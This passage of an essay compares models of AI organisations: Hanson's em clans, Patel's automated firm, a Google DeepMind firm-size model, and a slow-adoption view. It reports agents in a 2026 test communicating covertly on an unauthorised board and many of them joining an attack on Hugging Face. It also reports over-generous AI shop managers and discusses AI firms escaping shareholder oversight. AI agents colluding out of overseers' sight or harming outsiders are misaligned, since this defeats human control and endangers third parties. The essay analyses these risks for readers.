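The economist Robin Hanson shares many of Shulman's assumptions but expects a more familiar kind of society. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of emulations, or "ems", that reproduce as exact copies, usually in whole teams. Most ems are copies that end after a short task. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that their economy might double roughly every month while their wages fell to near subsistence. All the copies of one original person would form a clan.

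Hanson and Shulman therefore agree that many copies would accept a short life, but they disagree about how large a group with common aims could become. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that small groups share values much more fully than large ones, both in biology and in human history. He says teams are more loyal than firms, and firms more loyal than nations. He adds that members who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly.

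Copies that do different jobs would adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learn in one mind. A clan of copies that kept returning to a single saved version would lose much of this learning. The version that was best on average might also be worse at every particular job than a specialist. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making copied minds even more loyal might make them less agile.

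Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits more cheaply. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans. Overcoming Bias' *Cooperate or Specialize* adds that industrial societies gave up the advantages of strong family clans to gain flexibility and specialisation. Em societies would probably be wary of copy clans for the same reason.

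A clan of this kind would be less dangerous than a superorganism because its members would work for many employers and have their own interests. It resembles the situation Grace described, in which copies of one AI serve different owners and do not act as a single strategic unit. But Hanson's argument about lost learning depends on how hard it is to combine the experience of separate copies. AI developers can already collect records from many copies of a model and use them to train the next one, which they could not do with human employees.

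### The fully automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that AI systems will routinely combine their experience. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems descended from today's language models. He is only 25% sure that the account is roughly right.

Patel's main example is an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of it could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, check every change to its software and answer every customer. Each copy would learn from its own work, and a central version would absorb the lessons through summaries or direct changes to its weights. The firm could then copy successful teams or whole departments. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that excellent companies have failed to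 take over every industry because they are made of people and cannot replicate themselves.

An extra worker would cost only the computing power it used. A first-rate engineer might become very cheap, because the firm could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies. The chief executive's job would probably be the most expensive. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year letting the central AI simulate strategies before choosing one.

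He expects the principal-agent problem to vanish inside such a firm, because the copies would all pursue one plan. But in a footnote he expects it to get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. The East India Company's directors also knew less than their agents in India, partly because letters were slow. Faster messages would not help shareholders who could not understand or check what the managers told them.

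A firm staffed by copies of one mind could also carry out more bad plans without being more willing to take risks, because the copies would share blind spots as well as loyalties. If ten human managers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing the flaw in a dangerous plan, the chance that at least one notices it is about 97%. For ten copies that reason alike, the chance remains 30%.

Patel relies on the market to correct such errors. He expects automated firms to become much larger than today's, but doubts that one would absorb the whole economy, because a firm without competitors would lose touch with what customers want. A firm that keeps making ordinary mistakes will lose money, but this is a much weaker safeguard against a single extreme project, because a company could gain control of a country or cause a catastrophe before the market can respond.

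| | Shulman's superorganism | Hanson's clan | Patel's automated firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fresh copies of a tested emulation, with frequent deletion | Copies and whole teams that adapt to different jobs | Copies that send what they learn to a central AI |
| Trust | Tested loyalty and shared aims | Contracts, property and some family loyalty | One plan throughout the firm, but weak control by shareholders |
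| Cost of a worker | Hardware | Hardware, paid for from near-subsistence wages | Computing power, with training spread over many copies |
| Ambition | Could seek to outgrow or conquer rivals | Mostly commercial, among many competing clans | Growth into many industries |
| Effect on risk | Will accept enormous losses of members | Closer to today's organisations | One mistaken judgement can affect every department |

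### How firm size might change as AI improves

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, build an economic model of some of these ideas in *Organizing Intelligence*. The model separates "competence", which is skill at tasks such as coding, from "coordination", which is the ability to work productively with others. The supply of people is fixed, but firms can rent any number of copies of one AI at a constant price for computing. AI agents can work in the same firm as people or form a firm of their own.

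The paper's example economy has fourteen people. Six are coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. The other two are coordinators, who score only 1 at each task but work better with colleagues. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills, so a serious weakness in either lowers it sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. An AI with a competence of 3 would therefore be more competent than any of these people working alone, but less competent than the team.

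Coordination determines the best size for a firm. If a firm has *m* workers with average coordination *c*, then

output per worker = *L* · exp[*φm*/(1 + *m*)] · (1 + *m*)ᶜ⁻¹,

where *L* is competence and *φ*, set at 1.75, measures the benefit of dividing up the work. The middle term rises quickly as a small firm hires more people, then levels off. While *c* is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because each worker has more colleagues to deal with. Output per worker is highest where the two effects balance:

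best size = *φ*/(1 − *c*) − 1.

| Average coordination | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (a coder or writer) | 6 |
| 0.78 (the average person) | 7 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for firm size does not include competence, so a more skilful AI makes a firm more productive but does not by itself give the firm a reason to grow.

In equilibrium, supply equals demand, every active firm breaks even and no newcomer could make a profit. An outsider can also reorganise the whole industry if the new arrangement is competitive and leaves no worker or consumer worse off. Imas and colleagues show that the resulting industry produces the largest possible total surplus, which is the value of its output to consumers minus the cost of production. Scarce human workers earn more than they could elsewhere, but the rent for a copy of the AI covers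 only its computing cost, because anyone can rent another.

As AI improves, firms may first shrink. If AI is good at tasks but worse than people at working together, replacing people with it lowers the firm's average coordination. A fall from 0.78 to 0.69, for example, would reduce the best size from seven workers to fewer than five. Once AI coordinates better than people, replacing people with it makes firms grow instead. Larger firms gain more from good coordination, so they replace more people with AI and grow again.

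The sharpest change comes when AI's coordination passes 1. A larger AI firm then always produces more per agent than a smaller one, and in a very large market nearly all output comes from one giant firm. With coordination of 1.25, a large AI firm could double its output with only about 74% more agents. If coordination improves further, the giant firm can supply everything customers will buy with fewer agents, so its workforce shrinks again while its output continues to rise.

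The model allows for both ways human restraint might disappear. In one example, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its specialists until none remain. In another, all twelve specialists keep working until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms made only of AI become cheaper and every specialist loses their job at once. The old firms in the second example could keep their norms and still be replaced by competitors with no human staff, which would remove the people who might have refused a dangerous order.

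The giant firm is still far from Bostrom's singleton. It has no army, and it only breaks even, because outsiders can rent the same AI and would take its market if it raised prices. A real developer that kept the best AI to itself would be harder to replace and could earn enormous profits. But the model also assumes unlimited computing power at a constant price, which makes growth too easy. Imas and colleagues stress that this is not a forecast. They think regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent runaway growth.

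*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar danger, unlikely but serious, that human-level AI could concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions. If the model's threshold is real, this concentration could come with little warning, because a regulator might see only small firms until shortly before a very large one appeared.

### What groups of AI agents do now

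Current AI systems are well below the threshold by the available measures. A 2026 estimate by Ord, cited by Imas and colleagues, implies that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40% to 60%. This probably understates the value of AI teams, because it ignores the time they save. In other tests, groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing over work or did not check the work properly. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent AI breakthroughs to agents working together.

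AI has nevertheless taken over a large share of some kinds of work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's paper *When AI Builds Itself* also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. People still choose the company's direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which gives a higher figure in its headline, reports that human review had become the new bottleneck.

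Anthropic describes a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and considers itself on that path. Such a company would still have human staff who could refuse instructions, but at most one for every hundred in a conventional company that does the same amount of work. Each would probably also understand less of what the company was doing.

Trials of AI-run businesses have been less impressive. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model handed out discounts and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. In a second trial that year, Anthropic added better tools and an AI manager, also based on Claude. The business did much better, but the manager was too generous in much the same way as the shopkeeper it supervised, approving requests for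 lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Imas and colleagues cite these trials as evidence that AI-run shops deteriorate over long periods unless developers surround them with a lot of supporting structure.

A much more worrying example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which led to OpenAI's first pauses. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a test, had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Imas and colleagues write that the agents were coordinating based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them.

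Unlike every other organisation discussed so far, this group had no founder and nobody gave it a plan. It formed during a test, communicated in a way its supervisors did not know about and took an action that could have harmed outsiders. Its members don't seem to have had any wider ambition. They made the same mistake and acted on it together, which is a danger in any group whose members have similar training and can persuade each other.

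The incident also weakens the assumption that similar AI agents will always act alike, since about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack. This suggests that a plotter could not count on every agent to follow the rest. It isn't good evidence that AI agents will restrain each other, because while some of the 500 may have declined, others may never have seen the messages or may have been busy with something else. The group was also not a superorganism in Shulman's sense, since nothing suggests that its members would have sacrificed themselves for it.

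### Law and the pace of organisational change

An AI system cannot own property or make a contract in its own name under present law, so a fully automated firm would need human owners. Courts can fine those owners, and governments can tax them or take the firm away. These powers restrain the firm, but they work poorly if the owners do not know what it is doing. A firm might also avoid having human owners. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some American laws, a person could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Courts have not settled whether this would work.

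AI workers' lack of property rights also undermines Hanson's alternative to superorganisms. His ems can make contracts because they own property and can promise to pay. AI workers that own nothing cannot make such contracts with their employer, so the employer has to rely on training them to be loyal. Current law may therefore push AI organisations closer to Shulman's account than to Hanson's.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change in organisations of every kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. An invention can be sudden, but adoption depends on how fast people, companies and laws adapt. They expect adoption to take decades, with people and organisations mostly staying in control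 and doing more and more work supervising AI.

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Also, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each company.

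They add that people can try a technology long before they depend on it. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

This argument is persuasive for established organisations, and Anthropic's bottleneck in human review supports it. It is weaker for new ones, which have no existing operations to redesign. Imas and colleagues report that start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar companies and have fewer layers of management. The difference is modest, but it has appeared within a few years of ChatGPT's release.

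Narayanan and Kapoor are also mainly describing the whole economy, but one fast-moving organisation might be enough to change the balance of power. An AI developer does not need to wait for hospitals, banks and car makers to reorganise before it automates its own research. The regulators who slow down medical software have much less control over how a company uses AI in its own laboratories. A few developers could replace most of their staff within several years even if the average organisation takes decades to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.
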